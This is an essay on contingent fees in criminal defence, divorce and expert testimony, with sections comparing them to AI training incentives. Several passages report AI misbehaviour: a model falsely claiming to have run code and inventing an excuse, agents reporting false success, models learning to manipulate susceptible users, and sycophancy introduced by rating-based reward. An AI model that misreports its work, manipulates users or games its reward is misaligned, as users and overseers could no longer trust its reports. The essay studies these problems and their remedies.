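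The jury convicted Winkler, and he challenged the conviction, arguing that the fee was improper. A lower appellate court held that such a fee always violates the right to effective counsel. The New York Court of Appeals called the fee plainly unethical but refused to make reversal automatic, so Winkler would have to show that it had harmed his defense. The court reasoned that hourly and lump-sum fees create conflicts too, and that the state can't guard against a private agreement it has no way of knowing about. An automatic rule would also let a guilty client and an unscrupulous lawyer keep the fee in reserve as grounds for reversal in case the trial went badly.

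Winkler couldn't show that the fee had harmed his defense. According to the New York Appellate Division's *People v. Winkler* (1992), evidence at a later hearing showed that Winkler himself had wanted only an acquittal and had opposed a guilty plea or any lesser charge. In *Winkler v. Keane* (1993), the Second Circuit agreed with him that the extra $25,000 had created an actual conflict of interest, but let stand the finding that it had done no harm. The lawyer's only professional penalty was an admonition.

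It is hard to sympathize with a client who raised his lawyer's bonus himself. But a defendant's determination to go to trial depends partly on what his lawyer has told him about his chances, and a hearing nine years after the trial was unlikely to establish how much the lawyer had influenced him. Courts that require proof of harm will mostly catch careless lawyers. This is a reason to ban the fee in advance, if it is worse than the fees that would replace it.

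### Whether the usual fees are any better

Lushing argues that a contingent fee is no worse than the usual fees. Criminal lawyers usually insist on a flat fee in advance, since clients in prison seldom pay, and one manual's advice is to collect "while the tears are flowing." A lawyer who has already been paid earns nothing more by going to trial. Chief Justice Warren Burger estimated in 1970 that about 90% of defendants plead guilty. Lushing adds that hourly lawyers may oppose even a sound bargain so that they can keep billing. Since the usual fees also create conflicts of interest, he sees no reason to ban only the contingent one. He would permit it, encourage versions graded by result, and have lawyers disclose the fee to the judge. He also relies on lawyers' professional pride and dislike of losing, which affect them under every fee.

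Lushing also argues that a lawyer who earns nothing from a conviction will take only very strong cases, which the client should usually take to trial anyway. The numbers above partly support this. If preparation costs $15,000 before the trial's $5,000, the lawyer needs a 40% chance of acquittal to break even on a $50,000 fee, so she would turn away cases with worse odds. But suppose she accepts a case at 80%, does the preparation, and then a new witness cuts the chance to 30%. The client should now take the 10 years. Lushing replies that no sensible lawyer fights on for an improbable acquittal, but this lawyer has already spent her $15,000, so going to trial is still worth an expected $10,000 to her.

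His argument about consistency is stronger. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets the federal government seize certain defendants' assets on conviction, including money meant for their lawyers. The Court said such defendants might find lawyers willing to work in the hope of payment after an acquittal, which is a contingent fee in practice. The ban also covers clients for whom the conflict would be easier to fix. In *Ethics Opinion 714*, the New York County Lawyers' Association applied it to cases in which a company faces a large fine and no individual risks prison. The lawyer in such a case can't gain a larger fee by risking a longer prison sentence for her client, and the company could pay her a share of whatever she saves it, by plea or by trial, much like an injury lawyer's percentage.

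Pamela Karlan's *Contingent Fees and Criminal Cases* (1993) agrees that the standard explanations rest on supposed differences between civil and criminal practice that have little basis in fact. She looks for a better explanation in the pool of clients. Simple arithmetic suggests why the pool matters. If a lawyer needs an average of $5,000 a case and wins one in ten, each client who wins must pay $50,000. Clients with the best chances of acquittal would do better with a flat fee, and as they left the pool, the price for the rest would rise. This might keep contingent fees rare even if they were legal, but it isn't much of a reason to forbid them.

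Nobody has good data on how lawyers behave under acquittal fees, because few lawyers admit to charging them. Flat fees are much better documented, and the evidence isn't reassuring. Lemos describes a lawyer in McDuffie County, Georgia, who defended all the county's poor defendants for a fixed contract sum while also running a private practice. Unless he got a court order, he had to pay for any investigator out of his fee. From 1993 through 1998, 262 of his clients pleaded guilty to felonies, and he took 14 felony cases to trial, two of them before juries. Most of the clients first met him in court.

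One county is weak evidence, since the clients might have pleaded guilty under any lawyer. A working paper, *Compensation and Incentives in Public Defense*, attributes worse results under flat fees mainly to lawyers putting in less effort. Lawyers on flat fees reported 11% fewer hours on poor clients' cases, closed the cases 25% sooner, and were 36% more likely to close a case on the day they met the defendant. The paper finds no sign that the change in results came from different lawyers taking the work. Scotland moved most minor cases to fixed legal-aid payments in 1999, and Stephen, Fazio and Tata (2008) concluded that lawyers' handling of pleas there responded to how they were paid.

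*Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2021) uses court records from a large Texas jurisdiction to examine why defendants with court-assigned lawyers do worse than those who hire their own. Weaker lawyers taking assigned work explained little of the gap. Much of it came from differences between the cases, but the same lawyers also got worse results for assigned clients than for paying ones. Likely causes include reduced effort and a poorer match between lawyer and client, so the study does not isolate the effect of the fee.

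*Pay to Play* (Sukhatme and Jenkins, 2021) studies Harris County, Texas, where judges appoint private lawyers to defend poor clients and may accept campaign donations from those lawyers. A 2019 draft by Sukhatme and Jenkins, covering more than 300,000 felony cases, reported that judges gave donors over twice as many cases as other lawyers. The donors were, if anything, less successful at winning dismissals, acquittals and reduced charges, perhaps because they had less time for each client. The draft proposed relaxing the ban on contingent fees and paying appointed lawyers partly by performance. Its evidence shows that the present incentives are bad, but it can't show that payment by results would be better, because no lawyer in the data was paid that way.

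England has a different remedy. Tague (2007), in *Guilty Pleas and Barristers' Incentives*, argues that barristers generally earn more from a trial than from a plea. A barrister who recommends a guilty plea is therefore advising against his own interest, which makes the advice easier to trust. But in a study from 1970s Birmingham, 23 of 151 defendants complained, unprompted, that their barristers had left them no choice but to plead guilty. Tague thinks the study's explanation misreads how barristers are paid. Even if he is right, a fee that favors trials adds credibility only to advice to plead guilty, and a client whose barrister recommends a trial is back in Simon's position.

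The reason for banning acquittal fees in criminal cases is sound, but it also applies to the flat fees that usually replace them. The flat fee's bias toward pleading is at least as well documented. The calculation shows how much depends on the middle outcome, a plea. A lawyer who gets no reward for a good plea will tend to undervalue it, and correcting that takes a carefully set payment.

### Scoring that gives nothing for "I don't know"

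Like a fee paid only for an acquittal, many AI tests and training tasks reward only the best outcome. Under binary grading, a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer, a partial result and an admission of not knowing all score 0. The admission is like a plea bargain in that it gives the user a modest result they can rely on.

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. Answering scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should answer whenever p is above zero. Training by outcome reward also favors guessing. If one of eight attempts is a lucky guess and the rest score 0, the average score is 0.125, and the update raises the probability of that guess with a weight of 0.875. An attempt that ends with "I don't know" gets a weight of −0.125, the same as a confident mistake.

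A penalty for mistakes changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns

p − k(1 − p)

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make the model answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, set k = t/(1 − t), because k/(1 + k) then equals t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. The old American SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five choices, which corresponds to a threshold of 20%, the odds of a blind guess.

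At 75% the penalty is 3 points, and a defendant weighing the plea offer faces the same 3-to-1 ratio. Compared with accepting the 10-year plea, an acquittal spares him 10 years in prison and a conviction adds 30.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), mostly at OpenAI, used this reasoning in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to partly explain why models confidently state falsehoods. Some errors begin when a model first learns to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they argue, the model will likely get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because it has no pattern to learn them from. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but the tests that developers compete on discourage this. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know." They propose stating the threshold and the penalty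 in each test question, so that a model can adjust its caution to that question.

OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher. If each correct answer earns a point and each mistake loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

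A model that declined every question would have scored zero and beaten both. The weakness of penalties is that they can make silence the best strategy on hard material. In November 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong one. Only three of the models it first tested scored above zero. The rest would have done better by declining every question, although most people would rather use a model that answers some.

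Penalizing wrong answers during training seems to work. *TruthRL* (2025), by Wei and colleagues, gave models 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This cut false answers by about 29% across four sets of factual questions, compared with ordinary outcome reward. But under this scoring, a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, and that threshold doesn't suit every user. A person looking for ideas might accept a 20% chance of being right, while a pharmacist checking a dose would want far more than 90%. A developer setting the penalty faces the same difficulty as a lawyer drafting a graded fee.

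One way around it is to have the model state its confidence and let the user decide how much confidence is enough. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues trained models to give, along with each answer, a probability q that it was right. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty of (q − 1)² if the answer was right or q² if it was wrong. Under this rule, a model does best on average by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.25 for reporting 100% and 0.1875 for reporting 75%. Ordinary outcome reward made the models' stated confidence less accurate, while this method made it more accurate without reducing the number of right answers. Defense lawyers can't be paid this way, because a single client's verdict is almost no evidence of whether "40%" was an honest estimate. A model in training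 answers thousands of questions, so the scoring can reward honest estimates on average.

### Agents that report success

For an agent, the outcome between success and failure is often a partly finished job. Suppose a coding agent has fixed eight of ten bugs. It could stop and report the other two, or try a rewrite that has a 10% chance of fixing everything and a 90% chance of breaking the program. If the agent is rewarded only for a complete repair, the rewrite earns 10% of the full reward on average, and the honest report earns nothing. Most owners of the program would rather keep the eight fixes than take that risk.

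An agent that has failed can also claim that it succeeded. A checker that runs the program will score the failure 0 whether the agent reports it honestly or not, so training does not favor honesty. If the checker reads only the agent's summary, or a person skims it, a false report will sometimes score 1.

In April 2025 the research group Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model and found that it often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When the model was challenged about one result, it said it had run the code on a laptop outside the chat. Transluce suggested several causes, including that a model rewarded only for correct answers has no incentive in training to admit that it can't solve a problem.

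OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports an attempt to supply that incentive. During training, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In later tests on coding tasks that lacked something essential, OpenAI classed 17% of GPT-5's responses as deceptive, compared with 47% of o3's. When the web browser was deliberately broken, the rates were 11% for GPT-5 and 61% for o3. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding the admission.

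## Family law: payment that depends on a divorce or its terms

Unlike a defendant weighing a plea offer, who wants as little prison as possible whatever the lawyer advises, a person who consults a divorce lawyer may not yet know whether she wants a divorce. She may change her mind several times before the final decree, and the lawyer's advice can influence her. *Interest in Marital Reconciliation Among Divorcing Parents* (Doherty, Willoughby and Peterson, 2011) reports a survey of 2,484 parents in Minnesota who were already going through a divorce. About one in four thought the marriage could still be saved. Among couples where both spouses answered, both thought so in about one in nine.

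Suppose a lawyer will earn $60,000 if her client divorces and nothing if the spouses reconcile. With a 30% chance of reconciliation, her expected fee is $42,000. If her advice cuts that chance to 10%, her expected fee rises by $12,000, to $54,000. She could lower the chance without lying, for example by returning a call about the husband's latest insult within the hour but waiting until the following week to return one about marriage counseling.

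She would also be hard to catch. Thelma Simon could complain years after her trial that bad advice had deprived her of a shorter sentence, because she still wanted one. But a client whose lawyer talked her out of reconciling may sincerely believe a year later that the divorce was right. So may a client who needed to leave and whose lawyer helped her do it. Asking both clients whether they are satisfied won't reveal which one was talked out of reconciling.

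The fee can also distort the terms of a divorce. Spouses often negotiate over money and children together. If the husband offers another $60,000 of property in exchange for most of the children's weekends, the wife's lawyer, on a one-third share, earns $20,000 more if she accepts. If she refuses, the lawyer earns nothing for the weekends she keeps. Kritzer found that contingent-fee lawyers in civil negotiations tend to concentrate on monetary goals, which could do more harm here than in most injury claims. The children have as much at stake as either parent, but they didn't sign the fee agreement and can't dismiss the lawyer.

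### The courts' reasons

The leading American case is *Jordan v. Westerman*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1886. The court feared that lawyers with a stake in divorces would induce people to seek them over "real or fancied grievances, which otherwise would pass unnoticed." James, in *Contingent Fees in Domestic Relations Actions*, lists the other reasons that courts have given:

- The lawyer acquires a personal interest in preventing a reconciliation.
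- Alimony is the wife's personal right, so she can't sign part of it away in advance.
- A lawyer who asks the judge to award alimony while hiding the contract commits a fraud on the court.
- The wife doesn't need a contingent fee, because judges routinely order the husband to pay her costs.

A newer justification is that distressed clients need protection from lawyers who would take advantage of them.

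Two cases James describes show that the worry about reconciliation has a basis in real cases. In *Polis v. Briggs*, a Philadelphia case from 1975, a lawyer negotiated a property settlement for a percentage fee. The spouses then reconciled, and the court would not let the lawyer recover under the contract. In *Kull v. Brown*, a Texas case from 1942, the contract gave the lawyer a third of the wife's share of the couple's property and barred her from settling without his consent. The court enforced his claim to the third. It didn't rule on the consent term, because nobody had shown that the couple had tried to settle or reconcile.

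The argument about support money is clearest when the money is for a child. In *Kyne v. Kyne* (1943), a California court refused to uphold a contingent fee in a suit to establish paternity and obtain support. A judge sets support at what the child needs, within the father's means, so a lawyer's share comes out of money the child needs. If the order is for $1,500 a month and the lawyer takes a third, the child is left with $1,000. But the State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion No. 1983-72* (1983) points out that injury lawyers may take a share of damages meant for a disabled client's future support. The best answer is that an injured person usually has to pay the lawyer out of the damages, while a family court can order the other parent to pay. The support argument therefore depends largely on whether courts award adequate fees.

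### Two California contracts

Maria Kary had already separated from her husband, agreed on a property settlement with him and sued for divorce when she hired a new lawyer, N. E. Youngblood, in May 1960. She agreed to pay him a $6,000 retainer plus a third of any property he won for her beyond the earlier settlement. Youngblood won her another $36,300, so his share was $12,100. The divorce court also awarded her $4,500 for legal fees, but Youngblood did not tell the court about the contract. Kary stopped paying after $4,600 of the $12,100, and Youngblood's assignee sued her for the rest.

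Justice Fleming's opinion in *Coons v. Kary* (1968) declared the contract void. Youngblood had argued that it couldn't promote a divorce that was already under way. Fleming replied that the court couldn't assume the marriage was beyond saving, and that no evidence showed Youngblood had tried to find out whether it could be saved before he began discussing his pay. Fleming also noted that Youngblood had dropped the divorce suit, sued for separate maintenance and then switched back to divorce, which looked like a familiar tactic for getting money from a husband eager to divorce. Youngblood was entitled to the reasonable value of his work, but he had already collected $10,600 for services that the divorce court valued at $4,500, so he got nothing more.

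Fifteen years earlier, in *Krieger v. Bulpitt*, the California Supreme Court had upheld a judgment for lawyers who defended a husband in a divorce suit filed by his wife. He had no money to pay them, and their contract gave them 10% of the property they secured for him, with a minimum of $5,000 and a maximum of $7,500. The court warned against the "dogmatic condemnation" of every contingent fee in a divorce, and said that where a marriage had failed, the best policy was to let it end.

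Courts have distinguished the two cases mainly by who wanted the divorce and whether the client could pay. How much of the fee depended on the result may be a better distinction. The *Krieger* fee varied with the property's value only between $50,000 and $75,000, so the result could change it by at most $2,500, while Youngblood's one-third fee had no cap. Fleming read *Krieger* narrowly, partly because the lawyers in that case had won a judgment only for the guaranteed minimum.

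### How far the ban reaches

The exception for collecting overdue support is easy to justify because the divorce is over and a court has fixed the debt, so the lawyer's advice can change neither. The lawyer's share still comes out of money meant for a dependant, but states accept this because the money might otherwise go uncollected. According to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, a 1985 Virginia ethics opinion allowed a contingent fee for collecting child support only if the children were older and would not suffer, the client was indigent and no other fee was practical.

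Other states go further than the ABA. Wisconsin bars contingent fees in any action affecting the family, including paternity, custody, adoption and the termination of parental rights, though it too makes an exception for arrears. Maryland's ban also covers fees that depend on child custody. Many of these cases have no marriage to save, so the bans must be meant to protect the child. The ABA's text doesn't mention custody, which is hard to defend if protecting children is among the best reasons for the rule.

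Washington has moved in the same direction. A state ethics opinion from 2000 allowed contingent fees in property disputes between people who had never married. The state bar association later withdrew it and suggested extending the official comment on the rule to parenting disputes, guardianship of minors, domestic partnerships and unmarried couples whose relationship the courts treat much like a marriage. The Washington Supreme Court's *In the Matter of the Suggested Amendment to RPC 1.5* (2025) published this proposal for comment. An amendment to the official comment took effect on September 1, 2026, according to the Washington State Bar Association's *Committee on Professional Ethics* (2026).

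The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Va. R. Sup. Ct. 1.5* leaves more to judgment, forbidding contingent fees in domestic relations matters "except in rare instances." The Virginia State Bar's *LE Op. 189* took the same position on fees that depend on a divorcing client's property award. A 2025 draft would have revised this part of the rule, but the bar's governing council had apparently not voted on it by the end of February 2026. The Virginia State Bar's *Highlights of the February 28 VSB Council Meeting* (2026) lists no action on the draft, and neither do the bar's reports of the council's June and October 2025 meetings.

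### The case against the ban

Potter (2021) argues in *Ridding the Family-Law Canon of the Relics of Coverture* that the ban began as a way to keep wives dependent on judges and husbands. Under coverture, a common-law doctrine, a woman lost her separate legal identity when she married. She couldn't make contracts, including one with a lawyer, and her husband controlled the property. A judge could order him to give her "suit money" for a divorce, but the judge set the amount, and a wife at fault in the breakdown of the marriage got none. A contingent fee would have let her hire a lawyer without first persuading the judge that she deserved one. Potter reads the grievances that the *Jordan* court wanted to "pass unnoticed" as those of wives who could not otherwise afford to raise them.

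Potter thinks much of this inequality survives in gender-neutral form. Until the final judgment, the spouse whose name is on an account generally controls the money in it. The richer spouse can pay a lawyer, while the other has to convince a judge that her claims deserve funding.

The ban's origins don't settle whether it does any good now, so Potter's stronger argument is the comparison with other fees and other clients. A lawyer who bills by the hour gains from conflict, and her bills reduce the property the spouses are fighting over, while a lawyer paid a percentage has a reason to settle quickly and preserve it. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't remove the concern about reconciliation. Suppose a divorce will take 200 hours, and the spouses begin to talk again after 150. At $300 an hour, the hourly lawyer has already billed $45,000. A reconciliation would lose her $15,000 of future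 work, but she could sell those hours to another client. A lawyer with a $60,000 fee due only on divorce would lose all of it. Her temptation to discourage a reconciliation is therefore greatest near the end of the case, when an hourly lawyer has almost none.

Potter's argument about distressed clients is the stronger one. People with serious injuries may be in pain, out of work and frightened, and the law still lets them sign contingent fee contracts. It protects them through required disclosures, a cancellation period and review for fraud. Nobody has explained why a divorcing spouse is less able to benefit from these protections.

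Critics also argue that the fee might encourage reconciliation, since a couple who stay together avoid paying it. But while avoiding the fee gives the client a reason to reconcile, it doesn't make the lawyer's advice any more trustworthy. And a woman leaving a violent husband would not benefit from going back to him to save $60,000.

Potter quotes Adam Shajnfeld's 2010 survey of contingent fees, which found "little reported empirical data" for the claim that the ban promotes reconciliation. This lack of data is a serious weakness in a rule that has lasted more than a century. But the ban is one reason data is scarce, since researchers can't easily compare divorces with and without contingent fees when almost no lawyer may charge them. A commentator in 1987 found that courts had held such fees void in every state except Texas, so Texas would be the natural place to look for evidence.

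Potter proposes a constitutional remedy, which is to extend the principle of *Boddie v. Connecticut* (1971) to the ban on contingent fees. In *Boddie*, the US Supreme Court held that a state could not shut people out of divorce because they couldn't pay court costs, which averaged $60, since only the state can end a marriage. Applying this to the ban would be a considerable extension, because Connecticut was charging for access to its own courts, while the ban rules out one way of paying a private lawyer. The Court had also warned against reading *Boddie* broadly.

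### What survives no-fault divorce

California's no-fault divorce law took effect in 1970. A spouse could now end a marriage because of irreconcilable differences, without proving that the other had done wrong. In its 1983 opinion, the State Bar of California concluded that a fee based on the couple's property wasn't inherently improper, as long as it did not discourage reconciliation. It suggested an alternative fee, hourly or flat, that would apply if the spouses got back together. (California has since adopted the ABA's ban.)

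Suppose the lawyer in the opening example would get $24,000 for work already done if the couple reconciled. Cutting the chance of reconciliation from 30% to 10% would then raise her expected fee by $7,200 instead of $12,000. The incentive would disappear only if the contract paid the same $60,000 either way, which would make it a flat fee.

The State Bar also noticed a conflict unrelated to saving the marriage. A client may want a low valuation of the couple's property, for instance if she hopes to keep the house and buy out her husband's half, but a lawyer paid a percentage earns more when the valuation is high.

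The *Jordan* court's wish to keep couples together is a weak reason for a ban now that the law lets either spouse leave. Two other reasons still hold. The client should be free to change her mind, and the children have an interest in the terms. The first reason doesn't assume that marriage is good, because a $60,000 fee payable only if the spouses reconciled would be just as objectionable. Both reasons support a ban on fees that depend on the divorce itself or on custody. They give much less support to a ban where the divorce is certain, there are no children, and a spouse without money is claiming her share of the property. In 1971 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a destitute wife's contingent fee contract after her husband had deserted her and left the state with their joint assets. The court thought the contract was possibly her only hope of recovering any of them.

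### Agents that can change what the user wants

AI companies reward agents for, or tell them to pursue, results that reflect a user's choice, such as a sale, a longer conversation or a thumbs-up. An agent can get such a result by serving what the user wants or by changing it. For example, Sierra's clients might pay for a "saved cancellation", in which a customer writes to end her subscription but ends up staying. The vendor earns the same fee whether the agent found her a cheaper plan or wore her down. This arrangement reverses the divorce lawyer's contingency fee, since payment depends on the parties staying together.

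Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) set out the theoretical problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary training assumes a fixed reward R(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. They let the reward depend as well on what the user currently wants, which can be written u, and let the agent's actions change u. An agent that learns from users' reactions as they come in is then maximizing

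R(s₁, a₁; u₁) + R(s₂, a₂; u₂) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ; uₙ)

where uₙ is what the user wants on day n. The agent can raise this total by doing better at what the user wants, or by making the user want something that is easier to supply.

Suppose an agent picks the news a man reads, and he rates the news each day. He prefers balanced reporting at first, but one day of news that provokes outrage is enough to make him want more.

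| | Daily score by his first preferences | Daily score by his later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced news | 5 | 3 |
| Outrage | 2 | 8 |

Over ten days, balanced news earns the agent 50 points. Outrage earns 2 on the first day and 8 on each of the other nine, for a total of 74, so the agent learns to serve outrage. The user would have objected beforehand, because ten days of outrage are worth only 20 points under his original preferences. He is grateful afterward because his preferences have changed, and under the new ones outrage is worth 80 points and balanced news 30.

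Scoring the agent by the man's first preferences would fix this case, but it would also penalize a tutor who gets a bored pupil to enjoy algebra. Requiring both the earlier and the later person to approve has the same drawback. Rewarding only today's rating works here, because outrage scores lower on the first day, but it fails when manipulation raises the rating immediately, as flattery does. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an aligned agent should maximize, and each either allowed influence people wouldn't want or was too cautious to be useful. The fee rule avoids the problem by removing the lawyer's stake in the divorce, so no one has to decide whether the client was better off divorced.

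An early experiment showed that the problem could arise in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, such as support for going back to drugs. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Averaging the models' behavior over all users would hardly have revealed the manipulation. Filtering out manipulative replies with another model sometimes helped but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

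A milder case affected real users in 2025. On April 25, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The usual test results were good, and users in a trial liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Because OpenAI had made several changes at once, the episode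 doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

Engagement is easy to increase in the same way. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-world Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes a companion chatbot that wrote several candidate replies and sent the one most likely to keep the user talking. In trials on the Chai app, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. These figures don't show whether users enjoyed the chatbot more or found it harder to stop.

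*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), by El and Zou, measured the side effects of making models compete for an audience. They trained two small open models to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. In one version, a model wrote competing messages, simulated people chose between them, and the training favored the winners. In the headline results, a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These increases occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

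These percentages are relative, so the largest may reflect a low starting point. The audience was another language model, which faced no consequences from its purchases. And much of what El and Zou measured is lying about a product, which misleads customers about how to get what they want but doesn't change what they want.

Experiments with people provide stronger evidence about changed aims. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. It also reports three experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot became surer they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and preferred it to the more critical version. The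 experiments didn't train a model on these reactions, but a developer who did would reward the chatbot that made people less willing to reconcile.

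## Expert witnesses: payment that depends on the verdict

A divorce lawyer paid a contingent fee might give her own client bad advice, but an expert witness paid that way might mislead the judge or jury, who never agreed to the fee. When a lawyer and an engineer both help an injured plaintiff in court, the lawyer can take a third of the damages. In most states she can't offer the engineer a share, or even a modest fixed fee payable only if the plaintiff wins.

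### Why an advocate may have a stake and a witness may not

A lawyer's argument isn't evidence, and everyone in the courtroom knows she would argue the same side whatever she privately thought. Model Rule 3.4(e) forbids her to tell the jury her personal opinion of who should win. The jurors have seen the same testimony and documents she has, so they can test her reasoning, and the other side's lawyer will help them. If a contingent fee makes her work harder, the jurors hear a better argument.

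Jurors need an expert because they can't easily test his reasoning. An engineer who thinks a weld failed will explain why, but jurors who don't know metallurgy accept the explanation largely because a competent engineer believes it. So his testimony is useful only if he would have testified differently had he believed something else.

Suppose a jury initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a faulty weld caused an accident. An engineer who examines the wreckage will conclude that the weld was at fault 80% of the time if it was, and 20% of the time if it wasn't. If he always reports what he believes, a report blaming the weld is four times as likely when the weld was at fault as when it wasn't, so the jury should raise its estimate to 80%.

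Now let s be the chance that he blames the weld even though he privately disagrees. The report is then

(0.8 + 0.2s) / (0.2 + 0.8s)

times as likely when the weld was at fault as when it wasn't. This number, the likelihood ratio, falls quickly as s rises.

| Chance that an expert who disagrees still blames the weld | Likelihood ratio | Jury's estimate after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 80% |
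| 10% | 2.9 | 75% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

An expert who would support the client whatever he believed is a second advocate, and his support alone is no evidence that the client is right. A lawyer is already expected to argue for her client whatever she believes, so a contingency fee doesn't make her support any weaker as evidence.

The jury can't observe s. If jurors think that experts with a stake in the verdict shade their reports half the time, they should move only to 60%, even when the engineer is scrupulous. So a plaintiff with a sound case may also do better with an expert who has no stake. An expert can shade a report without lying, since he can talk himself into an opinion when his fee is at risk, just as a defense lawyer who wants a trial can.

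Some old cases involved cruder arrangements. Woodroof's *Contingent Fees for Witnesses* lists an 1885 Michigan case in which a witness was to get $300 if the plaintiff won $1,500 and $500 if the plaintiff won $2,000, so he would get $200 of the last $500. Shaper's *The Contingent Compensation of Expert Witnesses in Civil Litigation* (1977) quotes a 1918 North Carolina case in which a doctor had told his patient that he would earn his 20% share by describing the injuries in a way that raised the damages. Shaper points out that civil experts mostly testify about damages, where judges and juries know least and most need impartial help.

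A few courts have disagreed. The Missouri Supreme Court remarked in 1941 that if a contingent fee made an expert's testimony false, the same inference would apply to plaintiffs, who have a larger stake in their own cases than any expert. This is true, but a court has to hear the plaintiff because he was at the accident, while it can usually find another expert.

### The older rule and its edges

The ABA's 1969 Model Code explicitly banned such payments in DR 7-109(C), which Heedy (1977) reproduces in *Professional Responsibility*. A lawyer could not "pay, offer to pay, or acquiesce in the payment of compensation to a witness" if the compensation depended on the content of the testimony or the outcome of the case. The lawyer could pay a witness's expenses, reasonable compensation for lost time and, for an expert, a reasonable professional fee. Some states have kept this wording instead of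 adopting the looser Model Rule 3.4(b).

The word "acquiesce" in DR 7-109(C) covers a case that North Carolina allowed, in which the homeowner's insurance adjuster could testify. Under DR 7-109(C), a lawyer who called him would have had to explain why she wasn't acquiescing in his percentage fee. The statute that the North Carolina State Bar relied on does limit the adjuster's stake. After a catastrophe, his fee can't exceed 10% of the insurance money, so if he persuades a jury to add $10,000 to the damage estimate, he gains at most $1,000.

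Texas extends the ban to companies that supply a witness. A company there offered to appeal property owners' tax assessments for $500 plus 12% of any tax saved. If the dispute went to court, the company would pay all the costs of the suit and take 50% of the saving. It also offered one of its employees, a licensed appraiser, to testify about the property's value. The state's ethics committee rejected the arrangement in Opinion 553 (2004), which the Texas Center for Legal Ethics publishes. The Texas rule covers contingent payments to a witness "or other entity", and a company can testify only through a person.

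The committee's answer is sensible, since a salaried appraiser has a reason to give appraisals that help his employer's sales. But it is hard to say where the principle ends. An independent appraiser who gets most of his work from the same company has much the same reason to please it, and the rule doesn't cover him.

The ban mostly doesn't cover consultants who never testify. The main reason for it doesn't apply to them, since no jury will rely on what they believe. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 875* (2011) lets a lawyer take a case on a contingent fee when the client has already promised a percentage to an expert who will not appear in court. In 2018, the Massachusetts Appeals Court declined to apply the ban to a firm that the plaintiffs in a malpractice case had hired to find possible experts, according to the Massachusetts Bar Association's *Massachusetts Appeals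 Court declines to extend prohibition against contingent fee agreements*.

A firm that finds experts is a harder case than an adviser who stays in the background. If it earns its fee only when the plaintiff wins, it has a reason to keep looking until someone agrees with the plaintiff. That search makes the testimony weaker evidence, even if every expert who testifies is honest and on a flat fee. If the firm approaches three honest engineers like the one in the example, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one blames the weld is 99% if the weld was at fault and 49% if it wasn't. A jury that hears only from that one should raise its estimate that the weld was at fault only to 67%, which is slightly worse than if a single engineer had a 25% chance of shading his report.

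States have disagreed about whether firms that both find experts and provide their testimony may charge a contingency fee. Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Opinion 458*, from 1988, rejects a medical consulting firm's percentage fee. It notes that some states allowed such arrangements if the lawyer wrote the contract carefully and kept control of the case, while others, including New York, considered the problems too serious.

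### Person v. Association of the Bar

Carl Person, a New York lawyer, represented ten plaintiffs in a $300 million antitrust suit against General Motors. They needed economists and accountants to testify but had no money to hire them. Person wanted to pay the experts only if his clients won, which DR 7-109(C) forbade, so he sued the bar association, arguing that the rule was unconstitutional.

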